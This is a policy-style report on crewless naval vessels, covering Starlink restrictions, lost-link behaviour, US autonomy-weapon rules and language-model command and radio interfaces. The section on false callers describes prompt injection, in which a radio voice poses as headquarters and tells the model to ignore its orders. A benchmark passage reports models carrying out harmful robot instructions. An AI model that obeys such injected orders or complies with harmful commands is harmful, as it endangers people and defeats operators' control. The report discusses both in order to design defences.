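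A deliberate restriction is much more likely than a fault. Enikos's *Ουκρανία: Αποκαταστάθηκαν οι ταχύτητες του Starlink* (2026) reports that in October Ukrainian specialists drove terminals into the European Union, where the terminals worked at 180 km/h. A fault would be unlikely to set in at a round number of miles per hour, or to stop at the edge of occupied territory. The evidence isn't fully consistent, because pilots sometimes reach 125 mph and at other times lose the link at low speed.

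Nobody has officially settled the question. The Pentagon's inspector general declined nine senators' request to investigate and referred them to the Air Force and Space Force. In November Representative Jim Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee, asked the director of national intelligence who was responsible. VietNamNet's *Mỹ cảnh báo xét lại ngân sách cho SpaceX* quotes his warning that Congress cannot keep funding government systems that the government does not fully control.

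The speed cap affected interceptor drones most. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at 400 to 600 km/h, and an interceptor limited to 160 km/h cannot catch them. The cap also slowed the drones Ukraine uses to strike supply lines up to 125 miles behind the front (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*), making them easier to shoot down. In Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a pilot describes a gradual loss of efficiency, with more drones needed for each target. Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* reports very high losses on some missions and the cancellation of others. The cap almost certainly made the drones less effective, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence comes from the accounts of soldiers, who have an interest in getting the cap lifted, and not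 from counts.

Most short-range drones were unaffected because they use ordinary radio or a fibre-optic cable. Boats and ground robots should also have been unaffected because they travel slower than 160 km/h (about 86 knots), though the dropouts at low speed could affect them too. More important for navies, somebody far from the battlefield could change overnight what a military link would carry, without telling its users.

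### Russian and Iranian terminals

SpaceX has also had trouble keeping unauthorized users off its network, both on land and at sea. In June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, reported that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a group of Russian drone boats heading for the Odesa region, each carrying a Starlink terminal. This claim comes from one Ukrainian official on social media. Russia has no equivalent of Starlink for steering boats beyond the horizon, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*, so its units buy terminals in other countries.

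Since February, SpaceX has tied each Ukrainian terminal to a person's government ID number and refused service to unregistered terminals in the region. Some Russian units respond by paying Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them. A speed limit on terminals would not stop drone boats from using them, because the boats move no faster than cars.

The Iranian case is less certain. On 28 November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Iran had used Starlink in attacks on American forces after the United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February. Four people familiar with Iranian operations confirmed the use to the newspaper. One source described a classified update to Hegseth, according to which Iran communicated with its forces and oversaw drone operations over Starlink while American strikes hit its usual systems. Al-Monitor's *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US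 forces, Washington Post reports* (2026) records that the Pentagon told Reuters it was not aware of such a report to Hegseth's office, though this statement did not deny that Iran used the service.

Some coverage connected Starlink to the drone that killed six US Army reservists at Shuaiba, Kuwait, on 1 March, but Arab News' *How Iran and its proxies use Western technology to wage wars* states that nobody has established whether the drone relied on it. Within hours of the strike, SpaceX began asking some customers who used terminals aboard aircraft for extra proof of identity. The timing suggests a connection, but the company might have acted on a mistaken suspicion.

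SpaceX could refuse service everywhere inside Iran, where it has no licence. But Washington has hesitated because Iranians have relied on smuggled terminals to get online since the authorities cut the internet during protests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran reportedly used Starlink to attack U.S. forces with drones*. The same report says the American military also broke the rules by flying one-way attack drones on a Starshield plan meant for ground use, and SpaceX raised the monthly fee for each drone from $5,000 to $25,000. Some military personnel felt "held hostage" in the negotiations.

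### The case for relying on Starlink anyway

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who studies autonomous warfare, told Reuters that users accept the risk of a Starlink outage "because of the benefits you get from the ubiquity it provides." Starlink is cheap, easy to use and available in almost any ocean, and its network of close to 10,000 satellites is hard for an enemy to destroy. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that without Starlink the US government would have no access to a global network in low orbit.

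Ukraine's search for a substitute supports them. Pilots told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that mesh networks need expensive equipment and often delay the video, and that mobile-phone networks cover only some areas and are easier to jam. Eutelsat's OneWeb has far fewer satellites and more expensive terminals. The Israeli service HiSKY works even inside Russia, but specialists have to be present during the mission. Switching is slow because many drones have to go back to the manufacturer to be reconfigured. For boats, both sides are trying fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, but nobody has yet solved the engineering problems of using it over long distances.

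The sensible objection is to relying on Starlink alone. If it were available 99.9% of the time, it would still be out for nearly nine hours a year. Adding a second service that works only 99% of the time, and fails independently, would cut the time with no link to about five minutes a year. The second link can be slow, as long as it can carry tracks and a command to stop. It should also have a different owner, because the Ukrainian cap was deliberate. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Reuters that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems", but the boats off California evidently had no adequate substitute that August day.

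### When a ship chooses silence

Transmitting in wartime can reveal a ship's position, even when the link works perfectly. An enemy can find the sender without decoding the message. One receiver measures the direction of the signal, a second does the same from elsewhere, and the ship is where the two lines cross. At 50 km, an error of one degree shifts a line by less than 900 metres. That is accurate enough to send a drone to look for the ship, or a missile with its own seeker to attack it.

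A boat that streams video all day gives anyone listening for its radio signal more time to find it. If it instead sent 100 tracks once a minute, at the data rate needed for four video streams, each transmission would take about 3 milliseconds and the radio would be silent more than 99.99% of the time. Aiming a narrow beam at a relay aircraft or satellite also makes the boat harder to find, although every antenna leaks some energy sideways. Sound spreads widely underwater, so a submarine that sends messages by sound reveals itself to anyone listening nearby.

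The danger extends to the ships that a crewless vessel accompanies. A radio report from Seahawk to an aircraft carrier exposes only Seahawk, but any reply exposes the carrier. A commander trying to hide a carrier group may therefore order radio silence, leaving the crewless vessel unsupervised even though every radio works.

A vessel that has stopped transmitting can still receive orders, because receiving gives off almost no signal. A station far from the fleet can broadcast an order to turn back or hold fire, and the vessel can pick it up without answering. Until the vessel transmits again, the people who sent the order cannot see what it is doing or know whether the order arrived.

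## What a vessel or vehicle does when it loses contact

On board a crewless vessel, radio silence looks the same whether an enemy is jamming the link, a satellite network has failed, as Starlink did off California, or a commander has ordered everyone to stop transmitting, and the software has to respond in every case. Because communication links at sea are poor, Dokkar and colleagues conclude that marine robots need intelligence on board instead of continuous human support. People still decide how much to leave to that software, but they have to do so before the vessel sails.

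### Declaring lost link

A common way to detect lost contact is a heartbeat, a short message that the control station sends at regular intervals. Each heartbeat that arrives restarts a timer on the vessel. If the timer runs out, the software tries its other links in turn, perhaps a satellite terminal and then a second radio. If none of them works, it declares lost link and switches to the behaviour the operators loaded.

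A timer that is too short causes false alarms. Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and one in five goes missing at random. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. A six-hour mission has 21,600 heartbeats, so a timer that expires after five straight misses would produce five or six false alarms. A timer that expires after ten would produce about one false alarm every 500 missions. Real losses come in clusters, because a wave or the vessel's own mast can block an antenna for several seconds, so the timer has to be longer than this calculation suggests.

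A boat that avoids collisions by itself can wait for the link to return with little risk, even though it covers 460 metres a minute at 15 knots. A remotely controlled ground robot has nobody steering it once the link drops, and at 20 km/h it travels 5.6 metres every second. It needs to brake almost at once, even if its software waits another minute before aborting the mission.

Heartbeats also have to go both ways, because jamming can block orders to the boat while its reports still arrive. Each message needs a cryptographic signature and a number that never repeats, or an enemy could record old heartbeats and replay them to keep the timer from running out. For planned radio silence, operators can tell the software in advance to expect no messages until a set time, such as 04:00.

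There is less agreement about what should happen when the link returns. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that a system should lose a permission immediately when the evidence behind it weakens, but regain it slowly. That seems right for weapons. If a single heartbeat signal were enough to unlock a launcher, a link that kept dropping and returning under jamming would repeatedly unlock it. A stricter rule might require two minutes of unbroken contact, a position check and a new approval from an officer, but the officer may need the launcher during those two minutes.

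### What the platform can do next

| Response | Where it makes sense | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground vehicle that depends on remote steering | A stopped boat drifts, and a ship can hit it or an enemy can tow it away. A stopped vehicle near the front is an easy target |
| Hold position | A short dropout in open water | The boat burns fuel and gives an enemy time to find it |
| Return | Surveillance that can wait for another day | An enemy can follow the boat and find its base |
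| Continue the mission | A long transit, or a task that is useful even without reports | The boat acts on old orders |
| Disable itself | Secret equipment that an enemy is about to capture | A false alarm can wreck a vessel worth $40 million, and a dead hull endangers other ships |

Uncrewed vessels are at risk of capture. In September 2022 an Iranian warship pulled two American sail-powered drone boats out of the Red Sea and kept them overnight.

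Operators can combine these responses. A sensible first step is for a boat to go back a mile, which may restore contact if it has only gone beyond the 28 km range of its radio. It could then hold position for half an hour and, if it is still out of contact, head for a meeting point well away from the base. It might erase its codes only if somebody climbs aboard.

An enemy who works out how boats are set to respond to lost contact can exploit those settings. If every boat returns when it loses contact, one jammer can clear a strait. Boats that continue are harder to disrupt this way, but they also keep following any mistaken orders.

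### Six hours without orders

Suppose a crewless patrol boat with a missile launcher is 60 nautical miles from its base and cruises at 12 knots. It loses contact at noon, with six hours of its mission left. Shortly before noon, an officer approved a shot at a specific enemy missile boat, which was still out of range. At 13:30 a ceasefire begins that requires both sides to hold fire and take their warships out of the patrol area. At 14:30 a fishing boat heads straight for the patrol boat.

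| Setting | 13:30, ceasefire | 14:30, fishing boat | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Adrift in the forbidden area | Cannot move out of the way, and the fishermen may board it | Six miles away, if the current runs at 1 knot |
| Hold position | In the forbidden area | Moves aside, then goes back to the same spot | Still in the forbidden area |
| Return | 42 miles from base and heading home | Gives way and carries on, 30 miles from base | In port since about 17:00 |
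| Continue | Patrolling the forbidden area | Gives way, or approaches if its orders are to inspect small craft | Starts for home after four and a half hours in breach of the ceasefire |
| Disable itself | A dead hull in the forbidden area | As for "Stop", but with its codes erased | Needs a tug |

The launcher needs its own setting for lost contact. If it locks, it will not fire. If the officer's approval stays valid, the enemy missile boat may come into range at 16:00, on its way home under the ceasefire, and the patrol boat will fire at it. An officer chose that target properly, but four hours earlier and under different conditions. If the software may also choose targets by itself, the fishing boat is in danger too. A small craft closing head-on could be attacking, but its skipper could equally be curious or asking for help.

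Returning with the launcher locked works best here, but mainly because the example includes a ceasefire. If an enemy landing had begun at 13:30 instead, the patrol boat would have been sailing away from it. The one-way broadcast described in the previous section would help in both cases, unless the enemy was jamming it too.

### Orders with limits

Operators can give a vessel more freedom while still limiting its area, time, target type and actions. The patrol boat's order could confine it to a 20-by-10-mile box until 13:00 and allow it to follow and report missile boats of one class, but not to fire. The Modern War Institute article reports similar proposals, in which machines would carry encoded boundaries, rules for aborting, and conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging when navigation and links degrade.

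Some of the limits are more reliable than others. The time limit needs only a clock, and an ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day. The area limit fails if spoofing gives the boat a false position. One precaution is to shrink the permitted area by the uncertainty in the boat's position, so if that uncertainty is two miles, the boat stays at least two miles inside the original edge. The limit on target type is the weakest of the four because it depends on how well the software recognises ships.

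The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator, and with the link down it can only break off. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the area limit was new in 2023. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area.

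Under these limits, people still exercise judgement, but they do so earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that in American policy, human judgement over force means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer who draws the box and sets the deadline exercises this judgement. But the officer has to predict which ships will be in the box, whereas someone watching a live picture could see which ships are there.

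Critics can object that the situation may change after the officer has decided. Supporters can reply that limits can be set to expire. If the officer's approval of the shot had expired at 13:00, the patrol boat would not have fired at 16:00. If a ceasefire is equally likely to begin at any moment in the six hours, the chance that an approval is still valid when the ceasefire begins is one in six for a one-hour approval and one in two for a three-hour approval.

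Time limits on approvals work well when circumstances change slowly, but they would not help a crew that surrendered five minutes after the boat lost contact. Short limits also have a military drawback, since an enemy who guesses that approvals last an hour can jam communications for 61 minutes and then sail past. Commanders will therefore want longer limits where jamming is worst and they can see least.

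### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine the period without human control can be much shorter. Many drones in the war have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 km/h a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds.

The final stretch matters so much because the drone is then far from its pilot and close to any jammer near the target. If the pilot is 10 km away and a jammer of equal power stands beside the target, the formula in the previous section shows that the jamming is 400 times as strong as the pilot's signal when the drone is 500 metres from the target. Trees and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

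In a simple version of this guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software stores that patch of the picture, searches each new frame for the closest match and steers to keep it in the centre. It keeps updating the stored patch because the target looks larger as the drone gets closer.

If a drone's camera has a 90-degree lens and produces a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a tank 7 metres long is only 9 pixels across at 500 metres. The tracking software can switch to a similar shape nearby or lose the target in smoke. A red cross one metre wide would be about one pixel across at that distance, so the pilot may not see it either unless another drone is watching from closer in.

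Success rates are uncertain. Claims of large improvements tend to come from makers and from units that use the drones, and a hit rate means little without a measure of the jamming, because machine vision adds more hits when more drones lose their link. Suppose that pilots hit with 80% of the drones that keep their link, and that machine vision guides half of those that lose it to a hit. Machine vision would then raise hits from 32 to 62 if jamming cut off 60 of 100 drones, but only from 72 to 77 if it cut off 10.

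The 500-metre figure also doesn't show whether the pilot or the software selected the target. If the pilot marked one particular vehicle, he or she made that decision about 18 seconds before impact, and little is likely to have changed since. If the software searched the area and picked the vehicle itself, no person chose that target. The Department of Defense directive classifies a weapon that homes in on a target selected by an operator as semi-autonomous, and one that selects its own target as autonomous.

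The directive also lets an operator select a group of targets, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", but a general class of targets or one model of tank is too broad. An order to fire at any missile boat of a given class inside the box therefore does not select a target. A patrol boat that carried out the order would be an autonomous weapon system, even if its other limits were tight.

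### The American rule for lost communications

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on crewless platforms would not, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", by themselves select and engage targets, or specific groups of targets, that an authorised human operator had not already selected. An administrative revision in 2017 kept the rule.

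In the patrol example, this rule would protect the fishing boat, because no officer had selected it. It would not by itself prevent the shot at the missile boat, which an officer had selected before contact failed. Preventing that shot would depend on the directive's separate requirement to complete engagements within the time the commander intended.

The 2023 version no longer contains the rule, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still limits such a weapon to targets that an operator has selected. Designers now have to infer from that definition a restriction that was explicit in the 2012 version. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, and senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside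 the rule.

The directive's 2012 text listed communications degradation, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and the 2023 text still does. The 2023 text adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a dropped link does not automatically require a weapon to hold fire.

One of the exemptions creates a harder problem. Since 2023, a weapon that defends a crewless vessel by selecting and engaging equipment, such as incoming missiles or drones, has not needed the senior review if an operator supervises it. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could now put a supervised system such as Aegis on a crewless vessel without special approval. "Supervised" here means human on the loop, so nobody can stop the weapon if the command link fails. The directive does not say whether the exemption still applies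 in that case. On a cautious reading it does not, and the weapon should lock unless senior officials have approved it to fire unsupervised. But locking the weapon leaves the vessel defenceless, which gives an enemy planning an attack a strong reason to jam the link first.

This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies notes in *Defining Autonomy* that the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. The update was due by 3 September, but no new text appears to have been published by early December 2026.

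## Giving orders and talking by radio in ordinary language

Operators usually use menus, forms and charts to enter orders that set an area, a deadline and a list of permitted targets in a format the vessel's software can follow. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to interpret and produce ordinary language, would let an officer say or type these orders instead.

Navies also want language models to answer bridge radio calls from other ships, because a crewless ship has nobody aboard to do it. When an operator gives an order, the main danger is that the software misunderstands it. Radio calls add another risk, which is that the software obeys a stranger who has no authority over the vessel.

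### From a spoken order to a moving boat

Suppose an officer tells a crewless boat, "Patrol Three, stay five miles north of the lead ship until sixteen hundred." A careful design would handle this in seven steps:

| Step | How an error can enter | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text | "Five" becomes "nine" | The read-back |
| 2. The language model interprets the text | It picks the wrong ship as the lead ship | The read-back, if it names the ship |
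| 3. The model translates the order into a fixed set of permitted commands | It drops the deadline or invents an action | A format check, which rejects missing fields and unknown actions |
| 4. Ordinary software checks the command against limits on area, speed and weapons | The command is wrong but within the limits | The read-back |
| 5. The system reads the command back | It repeats the officer's words, not the command | Testing before the system enters service |
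| 6. The officer approves | The officer says yes without listening | A second person, for dangerous commands |
| 7. The boat carries out the command | Jamming blocks the message, or the boat acts on it twice | An acknowledgement from the boat, and a serial number on each order |

The limits in step 4 catch only some errors. If the recogniser turned "fifteen miles" into "fifty", the new position would probably lie outside the permitted area, and the software would reject it. But if it confused "five" with "nine", which radio operators pronounce "fife" and "niner" to keep them apart, both distances might be allowed. Only the read-back can catch that error, and only if the system builds it from the finished command. If the system repeated the officer's words instead, the officer would hear a correct sentence while the boat went to the wrong place.

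Suppose a control room gives 200 orders a day and the first three steps get 5% of them wrong, producing ten wrong commands. If the checks reject four and the officers notice 90% of the other six, about one wrong command gets through every two days. If tired officers notice only half of the six, three get through every day.

The language model can run at the control station, so only the finished command crosses the command link. A command is as short as a track report, so this works even on a slow link.

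### "Keep that boat away from the convoy"

A read-back works less well if the order itself is vague. Suppose an officer is escorting supply ships with an armed crewless patrol boat. A fishing boat is 4 miles from the convoy and approaching at 10 knots, and the officer says, "Keep that boat away from the convoy." The order has at least three readings:

| Reading | What the patrol boat does | The danger |
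|---|---|---|
| Warn it | Moves between the fishing boat and the convoy, calls by radio and flashes its lights | A real attacker ignores the warning |
| Block it | Cuts across the fishing boat's bow to force a turn | A collision |
| Disable it | Fires | It kills fishermen who had not noticed the convoy |

"That boat" may be unclear too, if the screen shows two.

Oliver Thompson, director of engineering at the British firm MarineAI, calls this the "genie problem". RINA's *Autonomy as a capability multiplier* explains that an operator may give an instruction they believe is precise, and the system may technically fulfil it with a result nobody expected. For example, the system could keep the convoy away from the fishing boat by turning the whole convoy round. Thompson says the software should propose options and leave the authority to act with people, although he accepts that it can carry out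 more bounded tasks, such as navigation, by itself.

When an order is unclear, the system should ask a specific question, such as: "Track 14, fishing boat, four miles north-east. Warn it and keep it one mile from the convoy. No contact, no firing. Correct?" A reply of "please clarify" would leave the officer to guess what was unclear, whereas a yes to this question confirms the target, the method and the distance. Because the question proposes the mildest reading of the order, a hasty yes does little harm, and an officer who wants force has to ask for it.

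Asking an officer to clarify an order takes time. In a ten-second exchange the fishing boat travels about 50 metres, which hardly matters. An explosive boat at 40 knots would cover 200 metres, and from a mile out it would reach the convoy in 90 seconds. Officers would also soon tire of a system that queried every order. It makes sense to ask only when the possible meanings of an order would have very different consequences, and to agree on a default before sailing in case the link drops before anyone answers.

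### How often the models get it wrong

Air traffic control messages depend on the same kinds of detail as orders to a ship. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 real radio messages between controllers and pilots on the ground at Singapore's Changi Airport. A model had to identify the type of action and every critical detail, such as the callsign, the taxiway and the point where the aircraft must stop. With accurate written transcripts, the best model, GPT-5.1, got everything right in 42% of messages. The leading models usually recognised callsigns but had far more trouble with runways and conditions.

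GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 16% to zero when speech-recognition software supplied the transcripts. This is limited evidence against using AI for radio messages, because GPT-4o-mini was among the weaker models and nobody had tuned either program for aviation. Each model also received one message at a time, without the surrounding conversation that a controller would have followed.

Models do much better when the vocabulary is small. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a test of 50 plain-language commands to industrial machinery. GPT-5 carried out 48 correctly and GPT-5 mini 49, while two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, carried out 45 each. But at GPT-5's 96% accuracy, the chance of carrying out 20 orders without a mistake is only 44%. In one error, a model ran its commands twice. On a boat, repeating "turn 30 degrees to starboard" would cause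 a 60-degree turn, while repeating "steer 090" would do no harm.

Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, built several of the seven steps for simulated robots: speech translation, a safety filter, a list of permitted actions and a format check. They chose a model small enough to run on modest hardware. Before training, and with no examples in its prompt, the model never produced a plan that passed the format check. After training on 2,063 sample commands, it passed 72% of the time, and 98% of the time when the prompt also included two examples. A plan can pass the format check and still send the robots to the wrong place, so the 98% figure doesn't measure how often the system did what the speaker wanted.

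Hard limits enforced outside the model seem to make its plans much safer. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) cites a simulation by Wu and colleagues in which GPT-4 planned safe drone flights 37.6% of the time by itself and 95.2% of the time when formal rules constrained its output. It also cites evidence that models become less reliable over long conversations. If an officer sets a limit at 08:00, the checking software should therefore store it, because the model may not reliably apply it at 14:00.

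Designers also cannot count on the model to refuse a harmful order. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested models with harmful instructions to a health-care robot and found a mean violation rate of 54.4%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones. This gap matters to navies because open-weight models are easier to install on a boat that may lose contact.

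These figures will soon be out of date. In the robot-arm tests in *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model only a few months older. But those tests measured how well the models handled physical tasks, and a more skilful model can still misread a vague order.

### From JUDI to a $100 million contest

The US Army was working on spoken orders to robots before the current contest. Strachan writes in *Team Players* that the Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI) lets soldiers and robots talk to each other and uses statistical classifiers to infer what the soldier wants. Because a classifier sorts each sentence into one of the intentions it has learned, it cannot invent a new command, but it may fail on an unfamiliar phrase. A language model handles unfamiliar wording better, but Strachan warns that it tends to fill gaps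 with assumptions.

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of crewless vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) lists the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a special operations body, as the unit's partners. Firms that fail a stage drop out, and successful firms can go straight to follow-on contracts.

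Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to bidders. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" translates into a formation and a list of boats. An order to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" is harder, because the software has to decide what counts as a threat and the officer has not said what the vehicles should do if one crosses. The guidance also requires the software to work over intermittent links and to prevent "false assumptions of control". If jamming keeps an order from reaching a boat, the screen must not show that boat as obeying it.

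The drone swarm contest was planned as five phases over six months, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. The later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*. SpaceX and its AI arm xAI won a place with a joint bid, as did two defence firms partnered with OpenAI, one of them Applied Intuition. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* also names Palantir as a winner. Google won a place too but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, officially for lack of resources. Anthropic applied, but the Pentagon did not select it.

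Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not be used for targeting or weapons integration. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials want the same restriction on generative AI in general. It also reports that SpaceX and xAI are working on the whole project.

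A model restricted to translation can still affect weapons decisions. In the convoy example, the translation alone determines whether the patrol boat warns the fishermen or shoots at them. The model can be kept out of such decisions if its list of permitted commands contains no order to fire and officers use a separate control for that. If "engage" is on the list, the model can misread an order and issue that command by mistake.

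Nobody outside the contest can yet judge how well the entries work. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results after the contest. Evaluators have tested entries live and considered whether they reduce the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The most useful result would be a comparison with a good menu system that measured both wrong commands and time saved.

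### Speech or menus

The argument for language interfaces is mostly about training and speed. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the autonomous warfare group at the launch, wanted people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Any sailor can form a sentence, but has to learn new menus for each maker's control station. An operator can also task several boats with one sentence, which matters to navies that want one person to manage many. Breaking Defense points out that people speak faster than they type, and that troops in combat want their hands on a weapon and their eyes off a screen. That argument is strong for infantry but weaker for an officer who already sits at a console in a ship's operations room.

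Menus and fixed formats restrict the operator to what the machine can do. A menu for the convoy order would have separate entries for "warn", "block" and "fire", so the officer would have to choose. Tapping a boat on a chart shows which boat the officer means, unless the officer taps the wrong one. Typing "5" avoids the risk of "five" being heard as "nine". Chang and colleagues found the models weakest on places and conditions, and a chart works well for entering places.

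On ships, it makes sense to combine touch and speech, so that the officer taps track 14, says "warn it and keep it a mile out", and then sees the finished command on the chart. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) provides some older evidence for this arrangement. It describes MIRIAM, a language interface that researchers added to the chart display for underwater vehicles. Operators could ask MIRIAM how a mission was going, and it improved experienced operators' awareness of the situation in simulated missions. Asking questions is safer than giving orders, because misreading a question doesn't make a vehicle move.

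### A crewless ship answers the radio

Ships' officers use marine VHF radio, a short-range voice system, to ask what a nearby vessel intends to do. If that vessel is crewless, a person ashore can answer over the command link. When the link is down, the call goes unanswered unless the vessel's own software can reply.

The Defence and Security Accelerator, a British government body that funds military research, has been paying Marine AI, a company in Plymouth, to develop a language model for these conversations. Army Recognition's *British Navy harnesses Marine AI to improve uncrewed vessel interoperability and responsiveness* reports that the company had already done proof-of-concept work. Trials began in 2025 off Plymouth and Portsmouth. RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* describes the plan for a 12-metre crewless boat, Oceanus12, to talk with the Royal Navy's test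 ship, Patrick Blackett, and the Navy's large crewless submarine, Excalibur. Experienced captains would judge the replies and record their findings in a formal report.

The company had a model and a trial was under way, but the accounts of the trial date from its start and contain no scores. The model's ability to hold a useful conversation with an ordinary ship in real traffic is still unproven. Even a good result with the Navy's own vessels would be limited evidence, because their crews would know they were talking to an AI.

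Engineer Live's *Plymouth based project to teach autonomous vessels to ‘read’ navigation data* describes a related eight-month project between Marine AI and the UK Hydrographic Office, which publishes charts and sailing directions. Marine AI aimed to turn written directions and radio navigation warnings into data for its navigation software. This use of a language model is safer because people can check the output before the ship relies on it.

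If a voice on the radio asks, "Ship on my port bow, what are your intentions?", the software must work out which of the vessels it is tracking is calling and whether its own ship is the one on that vessel's port bow. It must then base its answer on what its collision-avoidance planner is about to do. Promising a turn to starboard while the planner held course would be worse than not replying. Britain's coastguard agency has long warned human crews against using radio to arrange how to avoid collisions, partly because they may be talking to the wrong ship.

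### Noise, accents and mixed languages

Speech is hard to recognise automatically over marine radio. *SeaAlert* (2026) tested Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on generated spoken distress messages with added noise modelled on real marine VHF recordings. Whisper got 29.6% of words wrong at medium noise and 36.2% at high noise. At the lower rate, if errors were independent, a ten-word message would come through perfectly about 3% of the time. Real errors cluster, so more messages than that come through intact, and many wrong words do no harm. But a single wrong digit that turns "45 minutes north" into "35 minutes" moves the reported position by ten nautical miles.

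Accents also raise error rates. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024) reports that an older version of Whisper had an error rate of 2.7% on clean recordings of read speech and 19.7% on clean but accented speech. Ships' officers come from all over the world, so a recogniser that works for a British crew may not work for others. Training a recogniser on the accents and vocabulary it will encounter should help. *AI Meets Maritime Training* (2025) found that the general version of Whisper was inaccurate on standard maritime phrases, particularly the names of ports and other places, and describes retraining it on recordings of speakers with South-East Asian accents.

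Speakers also switch languages. On the aviation channels in *Detecting English Speech in the Air Traffic Control Voice Communication* (2021), English appeared in 70 to 80% of speech segments, and Czech controllers mixed Czech and English within a sentence. A recogniser that expects English may turn a Czech greeting into English words that nobody said. Fishermen near a coast are at least as likely to use their own language, and they are the people most likely to call a strange vessel heading for their nets.

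When the software cannot reliably interpret a message, it can request a repeat in the standard phrases that mariners learn. It can also forward the recording to a person if there is a link. For distress calls, many marine radios can already send a ship's identity and position as data in a fixed format at the press of a button. A crewless ship should give this data priority over its own transcript of a noisy voice call.

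### False callers

Marine VHF radio cannot verify who is speaking. In January 2008, while Iranian speedboats manoeuvred around American warships in the Strait of Hormuz, a voice on the radio warned that the ships would explode. The US Navy later acknowledged that it did not know where the voice came from, and some suspected a heckler. The crews had to judge the threat by what the boats were doing.

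Unlike a human officer, a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the material the model reads. Strachan lists this among the risks of language models in command systems. A radio caller could speak the instruction, for example by claiming to be fleet headquarters and telling the model to ignore its earlier orders. Training a model to resist such attacks helps, but it is safer to give the radio model no power to change the mission. It could still answer questions, report calls to the operator and pass requests to the planner, which would check them against radar and the COLREGs. Orders would come only over the command link, with a cryptographic signature.

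That leaves requests that sound reasonable, such as "please slow down, I have divers in the water". Ignoring every unverified request would make the ship dangerous in a harbour, but granting them all would let anyone with a handheld radio stop it. The software can compare the caller's claimed position with radar, and a direction-finding antenna can show whether the transmission comes from there. Slowing down once for possible divers does little harm, but after the third such call from an empty patch of sea, the ship should stop complying and, if it still has a link, ask a person.

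## How many vessels one person can supervise

Navies want one person to supervise several crewless vessels because remote control takes so many people. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* calls the usual arrangement "many operators, many-joysticks, one-vehicle" and points out that every operator who works from a warship needs a bunk and food. But a person who supervises several vessels may be busy with five others when one sends a question about a suspicious radio call.

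Under supervisory control, a person gives tasks to vessels that steer themselves, watches them and steps in when something goes wrong. The supervisor has to find out where each vessel is heading, often after looking at something else for several minutes, whereas an operator steering with a joystick already knows.

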